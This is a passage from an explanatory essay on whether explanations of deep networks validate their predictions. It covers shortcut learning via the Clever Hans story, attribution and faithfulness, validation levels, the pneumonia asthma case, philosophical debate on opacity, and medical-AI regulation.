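# Whether explanations of deep models validate their predictions, and how they reveal spurious shortcuts

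## What are shortcuts, explanations and validation?

Clever Hans was a horse that appeared to do arithmetic before audiences in Germany in the early twentieth century. Machine learning researchers now use his name for models that reach right answers for the wrong reasons. Deep networks, which are computer models made of many layers of simple calculating units, are prone to this. Nobody writes down the rule such a network uses to tell a healthy lung from a diseased one; the network learns it from examples. Explanation methods try to show what a network's prediction is based on. Validation is evidence that a model's predictions are correct for the purpose and population for which people will use it.

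Hans was a horse whose owner, Wilhelm von Osten, taught mathematics. Von Osten asked him questions, and Hans tapped out the answers with a hoof. A commission of 13 people investigated in 1904 and correctly found no trickery, since von Osten did not know he was helping. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst worked out how Hans did it and published his account in 1907. In *Clever Hans*, Pfungst describes showing the horse cards with numbers on them. Hans answered correctly 98% of the time when the questioner knew the number, but only 8% of the time when nobody present could see the card. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans knew both. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right, compared with 29 of 31 when the questioners knew the answer.

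Tests with large blinders showed that Hans relied on sight. He answered correctly in 89% of the trials in which he could see the questioner and in 6% of those in which he could not. He began to tap when questioners bent slightly forward to watch his hoof, and stopped when they unknowingly gave a tiny upward jerk of the head at the right number. Pfungst then gave these cues on purpose. When he asked for 3 plus 4 but stayed bent forward until the count reached 14, Hans tapped 14.

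More performances of the usual kind would never have revealed this. The questioner knew the answer and stood in the horse's view, so a horse that could watch heads would have done as well as one that could add.

### Why a test score can hide a shortcut

Developers train a network on examples with known answers, called labels, such as chest X-rays that each come with a record of whether the patient had pneumonia. Training gradually adjusts the network's numerical weights to reduce its errors on those examples. A large network can memorise the examples it trains on, so developers first set aside some of the labelled examples, usually at random, and score the trained network on this held-out test set.

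Randomly splitting the data into training and test sets guards against memorising, but not against a quirk of the whole collection, because both sets inherit it. If nine in ten of the diseased patients' scans carry a certain tag, about nine in ten will carry it in each set, so a network that reads the tag gets a higher test score. Pathak, Gupta and Jain (2026) point out in *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* that such splits preserve the same biases in both sets and so mask a network's reliance on them.

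As a toy example in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to distinguish stars from moons. In the training images, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily classified new images of the same kind, but its performance fell to random guessing when the researchers moved the shapes, because it had learned their positions and ignored their appearance. At least three rules fit the original images (shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller), and no test on images from the same source can distinguish between them.

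A shortcut is a decision rule that works on the data at hand but fails when an incidental feature of those data changes. Geirhos and colleagues distinguish shortcuts from ordinary overfitting because a shortcut also works on held-out examples, whereas an overfitted rule works only on the training examples. They also concede that people choose which rule is "intended". Nothing in the star and moon images makes shape the right rule rather than position.

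A network can prefer a shortcut even when the proper evidence is also present. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) attributes this partly to the training objective, which rewards correct labels regardless of how the network reaches them. Shortcuts are also often easier to learn, and the incidental feature may be less noisy than the relevant one. For example, a metal token on an X-ray has sharper edges than pneumonia and looks more consistent from image to image.

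A shortcut exploits a spurious correlation, which is a link between a feature and the label that comes from how somebody collected the data and has no basis in what the model should predict. The literature uses the term more loosely. In statistics, it covers any correlation that is not causal, whether it arises by chance or through a third variable. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of tides and bright nights. The moon causes both, so the link between them is spurious in the statistical sense, but a model that predicted tides from the brightness of the night might do reasonably well.

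Bell and Wang reviewed 287 machine-learning papers and found that only 12 defined spurious correlation in causal terms. Many more called a correlation spurious because it failed to hold on new data (126 papers), was irrelevant to the task (104), could do harm (80) or would not be used by a human (53). Some papers gave more than one of these reasons.

In practice, a link can be spurious in one sense and not in another. Waterbirds appear against water more often than landbirds do, so a network that looks at the background is using a fact about the world, though it will misjudge a duck in a field. *Navigating Shortcuts* calls such links world-induced and separates them from sampling-induced ones, such as a photographer's signature that happens to appear only on the waterbird pictures. A hospital tag is also sampling-induced. Whether the background counts as spurious is less clear and depends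 on what the user wants the model to do.

### Kinds of explanation

Most explanation methods are post hoc, meaning that a separate procedure, run after training, produces an explanation of the model's output. These methods differ considerably in what their explanations consist of.

Attribution gives each input feature a score for how much it contributed to a particular output. In an image, the features are usually pixels, and the scores drawn over the picture make a heatmap. A bright patch over the corner of an X-ray shows that the corner mattered, but not whether this was because of the lettering there, the brightness, or the shape of the shoulder underneath.

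Concept-based explanation measures how much a model's output depends on a feature that people can name, such as stripes or a text tag. The best-known method, TCAV, comes from *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). A researcher collects images that show the concept and random images, then finds the direction that separates the two sets in the numbers that one layer of the network produces. For every image of a class, the researcher then computes whether a small move in that direction raises the output for the class. The TCAV score is the fraction of images for which it does. A score of 0.9 for "text tag" in the class "pneumonia" would mean that the move raises the pneumonia output for nine images in ten, but the score does not measure by how much. Even a meaningless direction yields some score, so the researcher repeats the procedure with different random images and accepts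 the concept only if the scores differ reliably from 0.5.

One can also rank training examples by their influence on a prediction. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, survey ways of estimating that influence. Some involve retraining the model, while others use its gradients (the rates at which its output or error changes as its weights change). Ranking the examples by their similarity to the output instead takes less computation but gives weaker evidence, since a passage can resemble the output without having done much to shape it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a language model, Steerling, whose developers can show, for a given stretch of output, scores for the words of the prompt, the internal concepts that contributed most, and the most similar passages in the training data.

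A counterfactual image is a copy of the input changed as little as possible to make the model give a different answer. If erasing a ruler beside a mole changes the answer from "malignant" to "benign", the model may be relying on the ruler. Making such images can be difficult because an edit can easily produce a picture unlike any real photograph, and the model's answer to it may then mean little.

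Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the computation inside the network. Single units are hard to interpret because one unit often responds to several unrelated things. One remedy is the sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that expresses a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each feature has one meaning. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers could extract such features from models with billions of parameters by mid-2024.

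### Scores that add up

Many attribution methods share an arithmetical property: the scores add up to the output. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, state it for layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network layer by layer. If the input x has d features and R_p is the score of feature p, then

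R_1 + R_2 + … + R_d = f(x).

More generally, the scores sum to f(x) − f(x′), where x′ is a baseline input that represents the absence of the features. This sum equals f(x) when the output at the baseline is zero.

A model with two features is enough to see how this works. Let s be 1 if a chest X-ray shows disease and 0 if it does not, and let t be 1 if the scan carries a hospital tag and 0 otherwise. Suppose that training has produced

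f = 0.2s + 0.8t,

and that the software reports disease whenever f is above 0.5. For a diseased patient with a tagged scan, s = t = 1 and the output is 1. Against a baseline of s = t = 0, the score for the disease is 0.2 and the score for the tag is 0.8. The report of disease is correct, and four fifths of it comes from the tag.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, prove that three conditions fully determine the scores for any linear model: the scores sum as above, a feature with no effect on the output gets zero, and the scores for a sum of models are the sums of the models' scores. Each feature's score is then its weight multiplied by its distance from the baseline.

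However, the scores depend on which baseline is chosen. If the baseline is a tagged scan of a healthy patient (s = 0, t = 1, output 0.8), the same prediction yields scores of 0.2 for the disease and 0 for the tag. The arithmetic is correct because both scans have the tag, but anyone who looked only at these scores would miss the shortcut.

When features interact, attribution scores can be misread even with a fixed baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses the example f = x₁x₂ at x₁ = x₂ = 1. Against a baseline of zero, two standard methods, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values, give each feature a score of one half, yet setting either feature to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0. The score and the effect of removal happen to be equal in the tag model, but in general a score is a share of the credit under stated assumptions, and Sarpong and Commey warn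 against reading it as a causal effect.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities of explanations that earlier work often conflated. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model computes, and plausibility is how convincing it is to people, whether or not it is faithful.

In the tag model, scores of 0.2 for the disease and 0.8 for the tag are faithful. A radiologist would find them absurd, but they are useful because they reveal the model's reliance on the tag. A heatmap with the scores reversed would highlight the diseased part of the lung and look medically sound, but it would conceal that reliance. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) similarly warns that language models' fluent but unfaithful explanations can obscure spurious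 correlations.

Asking people whether an explanation looks right therefore does not test its faithfulness. Showing that people work better with it is not enough either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted content words, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights do not reflect how the system reached any answer. A fair test must also include the model's mistakes, for which a faithful explanation may look strange because the computation was strange. Because any explanation simplifies, Jacovi and Goldberg would grade faithfulness by degree and ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given model and task.

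### Levels of validation

Researchers can check a model's predictions at several levels, and the tag model's results differ from level to level. Suppose staff at the first hospital tag every diseased patient's scan and no healthy patient's.

| Scan | s | t | Output | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased, first hospital | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | disease (right) |
| Healthy, first hospital | 0 | 0 | 0.0 | no disease (right) |
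| Diseased, hospital that uses no tags | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | no disease (wrong) |
| Healthy, hospital that tags everyone | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | disease (wrong) |

A same-source test uses held-out scans from the first hospital. In these scans, s always equals t, so the model's output equals s and it scores 100%. Any other model whose two weights are positive and sum to 1 would also score 100%, as would the intended model, f = s. They would all still score 100% on a larger test set from the same hospital.

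External validation uses data from a source that supplied none of the training data. At a hospital without tags, the model misses every diseased patient, and at one that tags everybody, it reports disease in every healthy patient. Either result reveals a failure but not its cause, since the scanners and patients will also differ. Testing at a second hospital with the same tagging habit would not expose the shortcut. Bell and Wang add that researchers who ask for generalisation rarely specify to what. No model can work on every population, so anyone claiming external validity needs to specify which populations the claim covers.

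An intervention test adds, removes or alters one feature of the input and measures how the output changes. Erasing the tag from a diseased patient's scan lowers the output from 1 to 0.2, which links the failure to the tag. The tester has to suspect the tag first and then remove it properly. Pfungst's trials with smaller blinders show how incomplete removal can mislead. In 39 of 108 trials, nobody could be sure whether Hans had peered round the edge, and he got 72% of those right. Von Osten counted such trials as ones in which the horse could not see, and by that count Hans would have answered about half the questions correctly without seeing the questioner.

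A trial in use tests the model in the setting where people will rely on it, and tracks the resulting decisions and, in medicine, what happens to the patients. It can expose faults that don't show up in tests on stored data. For example, if staff at the first hospital attach the tag only after a doctor has made the diagnosis, every diseased scan in the archive will have a tag, but the patients the model is supposed to diagnose won't have one yet.

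## Is an explanation needed before a deep network is used in science?

Scientists adopted deep networks because they predicted well, before anyone had a good theory of why. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, contrasts this with physics and chemistry, where understanding usually came first and led to reliable technology. Researchers disagree about whether the missing theory is a reason to hold the networks back, and part of the disagreement is about words. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that machine learning papers used "interpretability" as a technical term though it had no agreed meaning. Someone who asks for an explanation may want to know which features a network relies on, why it gave one patient a high score, or what it has learned about nature. An argument for needing one of these explanations may not justify needing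 the others.

### Equal scores, different rules

In the toy example of the hospital tag, every model whose two weights were positive and summed to 1 scored 100% at the first hospital. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour et al., 2020) calls this underspecification, meaning that a training procedure can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training source. D'Amour and colleagues found it to be common in deep learning. In one experiment, they trained networks to detect eye disease in retinal photographs and varied only the random seed, which sets chance details of training such as the starting weights. The networks did about equally well on ordinary test images but performed differently on images from a camera type missing from the training data.

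The problem doesn't depend on neural networks, and D'Amour and colleagues also illustrate it with a standard model of an epidemic. Let N be the population, S the number of people who can still catch the disease and I the number infected. If β is the rate at which an infected person passes the disease on and D is the number of days for which that person stays infectious, then

dI/dt = βI(S/N) − I/D.

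Early on, almost everybody can still catch the disease, so S/N is close to 1 and infections grow at the rate β − 1/D. A forecaster can estimate this difference from early case counts, but not β and D separately. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.4 with D = 5 both give growth of 0.2 a day. Both versions fit the first weeks equally well, including any days the forecaster held back for testing. But the first predicts that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second about 15%.

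The argument for requiring an explanation is that several rules can fit the same test results but give different answers when conditions change, and somebody who could read the model's rule would know which one it had learned. In the epidemic model, for example, D has a meaning, so an epidemiologist can measure how long patients stay infectious and choose between the two forecasts. A single weight in a deep network rarely has a meaning from which anybody could work out what to measure.

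However, researchers can also tell the retinal networks apart by running them on images from the new camera. D'Amour and colleagues exposed the differences with such stress tests, without explaining any of the networks. Underspecification therefore shows that testing on data from the same source as the training data is not enough, but not that an explanation is needed. The case for explanation is better when nobody knows which conditions will change, because nobody can then design the right stress test.

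### What the stated task leaves out

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) argue that the need for explanation comes from incompleteness, meaning that the formal problem given to the computer omits something people care about. They distinguish this from uncertainty, which can be quantified. For example, engineers can calculate the uncertainty in an estimate of a missile's position, but they can't calculate the effect of a consideration that was left out of the problem.

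Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that when a system's objective leaves something out, an explanation can make the effects visible to a person who would recognise the omission. One of their examples is a clinical system that optimises cholesterol control without accounting for whether patients are likely to keep to the treatment. Safety is also hard to specify in full, because developers cannot list every situation in which a complex system might fail. In science, no one can write "knowledge" as a quantity for a computer to maximise, so a scientist asks for explanations and tries to turn them into knowledge.

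They also say a system needs no explanation if its mistakes have no serious consequences, or if people have studied the problem so well and tested the system so thoroughly in real use that they trust it despite its imperfections. Their examples include sorting post by postal code and aircraft collision avoidance. The second exception is a large concession, because it means that enough experience can substitute for an explanation. People still dispute how much experience is enough, and what to do with a new system that has none.

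### The pneumonia study

The best-known example of an explanation revealing an omission comes from a large mid-1990s project on machine learning in healthcare. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes what happened and then applies newer methods to some of the same data.

The project's researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. They compared models by AUC, which is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above a randomly chosen patient who survived. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. On one dataset, neural networks reached 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum of the patient's features.

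The researchers nevertheless decided against the networks. They were also trying a less accurate method that produced rules people could read, and one of its rules was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern in the records was real, because doctors considered asthmatics with pneumonia to be in great danger and usually sent them straight to intensive care. Caruana (2017) adds in lecture slides that asthmatics also tended to seek treatment sooner. They did so well under this care that they died at a lower rate than the general population. A hospital that sent asthmatics home because of the rule would have deprived them of the care that lowered their risk.

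The researchers inferred that the networks had learned the asthma rule because a less accurate method had learned it. No one found the rule inside the networks, and Caruana says in his slides only that they "probably" learned it. The researchers could have removed the asthma feature or retrained the networks without asthmatic patients, but they worried that the networks might have learned other dangerous patterns that nobody knew about. For instance, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The researchers went ahead with logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could correct that by changing one weight.

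Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a model designed to be both accurate and readable. They used 9,847 of the project's patients for training and 4,352 for testing, with 46 features for each patient. The model has the form

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ),

where E[y] is the predicted probability of death, g converts it to log odds, and β₀ is a constant. Each fⱼ is a curve that shows how one feature raises or lowers the risk, and each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of features. The model used ten pairs, so a doctor could inspect all of it in 56 graphs. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, a method that combines many decision trees and is hard to interpret. The original neural networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on these data, which would put them roughly level with the readable model.

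The graph for asthma again showed a lower risk, and the graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain did too. Caruana and colleagues suspect that those patients also received earlier or more aggressive care. The 1990s project had also used readable models but had missed the problems with lung disease and chest pain. With the newer model, a doctor can remove a misleading term or redraw its graph. The graph for heart rate exposed a fault in how the data were recorded. The recorded rate was zero for 91% of patients, and no patient had a rate between 40 and 120, apparently because staff entered zero for any rate they considered normal.

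A same-source test would not have revealed the asthma problem, because the test patients had received the same care as the training patients. External validation might also have missed it, since other hospitals would presumably have treated asthmatics urgently. A trial in use could have exposed it, but would have harmed the asthmatics whom doctors sent home. The researchers caught the fault before it harmed anyone because they could read the rule.

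The study gives weaker support to the claim that an explanation is always necessary. Reading the rule helped because doctors already knew that asthma is dangerous in pneumonia patients. They might have accepted an equally misleading rule that matched their beliefs. Somebody could also have found the problem without examining a model, by asking how treatment had affected each group's recorded deaths.

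Whether the rule is an error depends on what the model is for. Caruana (2022) points out that the unrepaired model suits health insurers, who need to predict what will happen to patients under the care they actually get. It becomes dangerous when a hospital uses it to decide who gets that care. The graphs are identical in both cases, so a reader has to know the model's purpose to judge whether the rule is an error.

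### Prediction and understanding

Some scientists would want an explanation even from a network that never made a mistake. In *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics*, Wetzel, Ha and colleagues (2025) base their main argument on two premises: the primary goal of science is to understand the world, and nobody can get understanding from a model whose workings are unknown. They conclude that physicists need to translate what a model has learned into concepts people can grasp. They also expect interpretation to help physicists find errors and tell meaningful patterns from artefacts of the data.

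In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, the philosopher Emily Sullivan rejects the second premise. She begins with a much simpler model, which the economist Thomas Schelling designed to study segregation. Two types of counter occupy a board, and a counter moves to the nearest free square if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other type. After enough moves the board is segregated, even though every counter would stay put if 30% of its neighbours were of its own type. Researchers can run the model with coins on a chessboard or in any programming language, and knowing more about the program would not show them why real cities are segregated. For that, they needed evidence that people move because of their preferences about neighbours. Sullivan uses the term "link uncertainty" for a lack of scientific and empirical evidence connecting a model to the phenomenon.

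She then compares three deep networks that are about equally opaque. One identifies melanoma from pictures of moles. Dermatologists already have extensive evidence connecting a mole's appearance to cancer, so link uncertainty is low and the network can add to their understanding. Another, Deep Patient, predicts a range of illnesses from medical records. It did surprisingly badly on diabetes without complications. Its developers suspected that this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so knowing that a patient had been tested carried little information. This suggested that the network was partly tracking doctors' decisions rather than disease. Its link uncertainty is higher, and its predictions are mainly a source of hypotheses.

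The third network predicted sexual orientation from photographs on dating websites. With five pictures of each person, its AUC was 91% for men and 83% for women. Its developers offered this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence both faces and sexual orientation. But the network had also used grooming and the conventions of dating photographs, which have nothing to do with hormones before birth. Sullivan concludes that the networks differ in how much they help people understand because they differ in link uncertainty, not in opacity.

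The comparison persuasively shows that outside evidence matters, but it doesn't show that opacity is harmless. Sullivan herself relies on heatmaps to rule out networks that use the wrong features, such as the snow behind a wolf. If the melanoma network were responding to rulers in the pictures, what dermatologists know about moles wouldn't support it. To reduce link uncertainty, researchers therefore need some idea of which features the network uses, and that is already a partial explanation.

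Philosophers still debate what kind of understanding is involved. In *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, Beisbart asks under what conditions deep networks can give people explanatory understanding, as he defines it. In *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, Jensen (2025) prefers to treat machine learning models as phenomenological models, which describe regularities without representing their causes. Sullivan argues in *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models* that a greater risk from error raises the standard for both external validation and transparency.

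### Models that are interpretable by construction

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks the demand for explanations is reasonable but post hoc explanations are the wrong way to meet it. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that people should make high-stakes decisions with models simple enough to follow, such as a short list of rules or a sum of graphs like the pneumonia model. She claims that a separate explanation of an opaque model cannot be fully faithful to it, and that a readable model is usually as accurate as an opaque one, or nearly so.

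Any explanation simpler than the original model must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched everything the model computes would be equivalent to it, and nobody would need the original. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong in one case in ten, and the user cannot tell which. Even an explanation that predicts the model's outputs well may use different features from the model. Rudin's example is a model that predicts reoffending from age and criminal history. Because both correlate with race in the American data, an explanation based on race could reproduce most of the model's predictions, even though the model never uses race.

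For the claim about accuracy, Rudin cites COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. It takes more than 130 inputs, yet three rules about age and past crimes are about equally accurate. Longer forms are also more likely to contain mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of the entries, the chance that a form with 130 entries contains at least one error is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. Rudin also worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms her team tried differed by at most 1% in performance. The team gained far more by reading the results, which helped them find and correct problems in the data.

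The proof about faithfulness is sound but establishes less than Rudin needs. An explanation can leave out most of a network's computation and still correctly identify that the network relies on a hospital tag, which may be all the user wants to know. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest grading faithfulness by degree, which allows for this.

Rudin's claim about accuracy is best supported for data in tables, whose columns, unlike the pixels of a scan, already mean something, such as age or blood pressure. For images, she claims only that developers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a later survey she wrote with colleagues, lists ten open technical challenges, including disentanglement, which means getting different parts of a neural network to represent different concepts. Where a readable model performs as well as a deep network,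 researchers have little reason to choose the network. In much of science, however, they turned to deep networks because they had no such model.

### Trust without an explanation

Medicine has long relied on treatments that nobody could explain. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and that how lithium stabilises mood is still uncertain. Doctors could justify both treatments by their results. Plausible theories about mechanisms have sometimes led doctors to use treatments that did not work. London concludes that accuracy matters more than explanation, and he would limit each machine learning system to the tasks it has been tested on.

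The comparison with drugs works best for a network that has passed a test similar to a drug trial. A trial measures what happens to patients who take the drug, whereas a held-out test measures how well a network's predictions agree with existing labels. The pneumonia networks did very well on held-out patients but might have done harm in a trial. Drugs also act on human biology, which varies much less between hospitals than scanners and record-keeping do. A good result at one hospital is therefore weaker evidence that a network will work elsewhere than it would be for a drug such as aspirin.

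Maya Krishnan, another philosopher, argues in *Against Interpretability* (2020) that people seldom want interpretability for its own sake. They want it for other ends, such as justified confidence in a model's outputs or assurance that it does not discriminate, and there may be better ways to achieve these. For example, an auditor can compare a model's error rates for men and women without knowing how it works. Wetzel and colleagues note that Krishnan also considers the word "interpretability" too imprecise to identify a real problem.

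Krishnan's argument is convincing when people can say exactly what they want to check. But auditors check only what somebody thought to ask about, and a favourable result applies only to the population they sampled. In the pneumonia project, people asked about asthma because they could read the rule. Doshi-Velez and Kim's argument from incompleteness applies to cases like this, where people do not know beforehand what to measure.

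In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021), Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma defend opaque systems using reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. People trust their eyesight in this way without knowing how the retina works. Durán and Jongsma argue that doctors can likewise be justified in believing an opaque algorithm's output if there is enough evidence that the algorithm is reliable, such as validation, robustness tests, expert knowledge and a record of earlier successes and failures. They add that a justified belief does not by itself settle what a doctor should do.

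One difficulty for this view is specifying what the process is reliable at. The tag model's perfect record at the first hospital is a reason to trust its readings of that hospital's scans, but not its readings of chest X-rays in general.

*Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning* (Scorzato, 2024) shows that the difficulty affects every estimate of error. Researchers can calculate the size of statistical errors because their distribution is known, but they need further assumptions to estimate systematic errors, such as those from unbalanced data selection or an inaccurate model. More data cannot remove the need for assumptions, because infinitely many models fit any set of data and give different predictions for the next case. An accuracy of 95% on a test set is therefore evidence about future cases only if those cases resemble the test set. A network's confidence scores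 are a poor guide to this resemblance, because the scores tend to become more overconfident as inputs move further from the training data.

Scorzato concludes that nobody can plausibly assess a model's reliability without interpretability. People have to judge the model's assumptions, and a deep network's assumptions are too complex to judge well. Yet his own example of Newton's laws shows that people can understand a model's assumptions without knowing whether they are true in untested conditions. The laws are easy to read, and they passed tests for more than two centuries before physicists discovered that they do not always hold.

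Peters (2024) argues in *Living with Uncertainty* that any inference from past cases to new ones can fail, including those that human scientists make, so demanding full transparency before trusting an AI system may be stricter than what we ask of the rest of science. Schuster and Boge (2025) argue in *How can we trust opaque systems?* that extensive testing may partly make up for a lack of understanding, but that it is unclear how to judge when the evidence is sufficient and diverse enough. On their account, explanation adds most when people want to use a network in conditions that differ from those of its tests, or cannot tell whether they differ.

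### Hypotheses that scientists test by other means

Scientists can use a deep network without relying on its output to be correct. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, applies an old distinction in the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, in which people come up with a hypothesis, and the context of justification, in which they give reasons to believe it. A chemist may get a hypothesis from a dream, as long as the experiment that tests it is sound. Duede argues that scientists can likewise get hypotheses from an opaque network without having to justify the network's suggestions.

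He takes an example from the mathematics of knots. Mathematicians describe a knot by its geometric and algebraic properties, and they suspected a connection between the two without knowing what it was. A team trained a network to predict an algebraic quantity, the signature σ, from a knot's geometric properties. The network was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, so some relationship probably existed. The team then used the network's gradients to find which properties mattered most. These were the real and imaginary parts of the meridional translation μ, and the longitudinal translation λ. The mathematicians combined them into a new quantity, the natural slope, which is the real part of λ/μ. Their first conjecture about how the slope relates to the signature was false, but they corrected it and proved the new version.

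The proof justifies the theorem and would stand even if the network had been badly wrong. The mathematicians did use an explanation, attribution scores, but only to decide where to look. Laboratory researchers do something similar when they use a network to select possible antibiotics and then test them on bacteria.

The objection about test data weakens this argument less than it weakens the others. If new molecules differ from those in the training set, more of the network's suggestions will fail, but laboratory tests will reveal the failures. The argument is weaker for candidates that the network rejects, because nobody tests them. A shortcut could make the network miss a whole class of useful molecules without anyone noticing. Scorzato therefore holds that the network's own reliability matters when people need to know how many solutions they have missed.

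Duede limits his defence to certain uses of deep learning. He thinks people will usually need to understand a network's logic when they treat its output as a finding in its own right or base a high-stakes decision on it.

### Outputs that people can check directly

An explanation is largely unnecessary when somebody can check each output independently, and mathematical proof is the clearest example. On December 2, 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, posted a five-page paper that settles the invariant subspace problem, as Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported that month in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every bounded linear operator (a well-behaved transformation) on an infinite-dimensional separable complex Hilbert space maps some closed subspace into itself, apart from the trivial cases of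 the zero vector alone and the whole space. The paper constructs an operator that does not, so the answer is no. An internal Anthropic model found the argument, and the company's researchers confirmed it.

According to the same report, a formal version of the argument also passed computer proof checkers, which use fixed rules to verify that every step follows from earlier steps and accepted axioms. The check works the same way regardless of how the model found the argument or what it learned from. People still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the original problem, but they can do that by reading it. The check validates this proof but doesn't guarantee that the model's next one will be correct.

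Predicted protein structures are a less clear-cut case. Networks such as AlphaFold predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, and biologists can check the prediction by determining the structure experimentally. Scorzato counts protein folding among the uses in which reliability rests on an independent check, while Duede cites it as a case in which a network's outputs are themselves the findings. Both descriptions can be right, depending on how a biologist uses the prediction. A biologist who tests a predicted structure is treating it as a hypothesis, but one who accepts it because AlphaFold has usually been right is relying on the network's record, and then it matters whether this protein resembles those on which others have tested the network.

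In diagnosis and forecasting, users usually can't check a prediction before acting on it. A biopsy may later show whether a network was right about a tumour, and next week's weather will show whether a forecast was right, but the doctor or forecaster has to act before then. If they had a quick and certain test, they would have little need for the network. They have to rely on the network's record on other cases and any reasons to think the present case is similar. An explanation can help them judge whether it is similar, for instance by showing that a prediction depends on a hospital tag, but it can't show that the prediction is correct.

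### What regulators require

Regulators in the United States rely mainly on evidence of performance. Before a new kind of medical device goes on sale, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally looks for reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective. For many other devices, the maker must show that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Neither standard requires the maker to explain how a network reaches its outputs. The FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) recommends that makers test on data independent of the training data and report results for relevant groups of patients. Transparency principles that the FDA published with Canadian and British regulators in 2024 include a model's logic among the information to communicate, but only if it is available.

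Explanation matters more in deciding which software the FDA regulates as a device. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act exempts some software that advises health professionals if the professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations and so need not rely primarily on them. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images, so a network that analyses X-rays is still a medical device however well its makers can explain it.

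The European Union's AI Act (2024) classes many AI-based medical devices as high-risk. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and robust, and Article 13 requires developers to make them transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Developers must state the accuracy they have measured in the instructions and, where applicable, describe any features that help explain the output.

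Article 86 also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them. This right covers high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as the triage of emergency patients, but not systems that are high-risk only because they belong to a regulated product such as a medical device. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk requirements until December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses and August 2028 at the latest for regulated products. The Act does not apply to AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, so it does not require a laboratory that uses a network only to study proteins or knots to explain the network's outputs.

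## Does explaining a prediction show that it is correct?

LIME explains a single prediction by fitting a simple model to the network's outputs for similar inputs. Its developers illustrated it with a model that predicts flu. LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, and they expected a doctor to use this list to decide whether to trust the prediction. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives this as an example of what people hope to get from explanations. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) cites a survey in which clinicians described explainability as a way to justify their decisions.

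The doctor can see from the list which symptoms the model used, but not whether the patient has flu, because LIME would produce the same list either way.

### The label does not enter the explanation

Baniecki, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2023), in *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth*, write an explanation as

E = g(f, x),

where f is the model, x is the input and g is the explanation method. The true label, y, does not appear. Two cases with the same input therefore get the same explanation, even if the model is right about one and wrong about the other.

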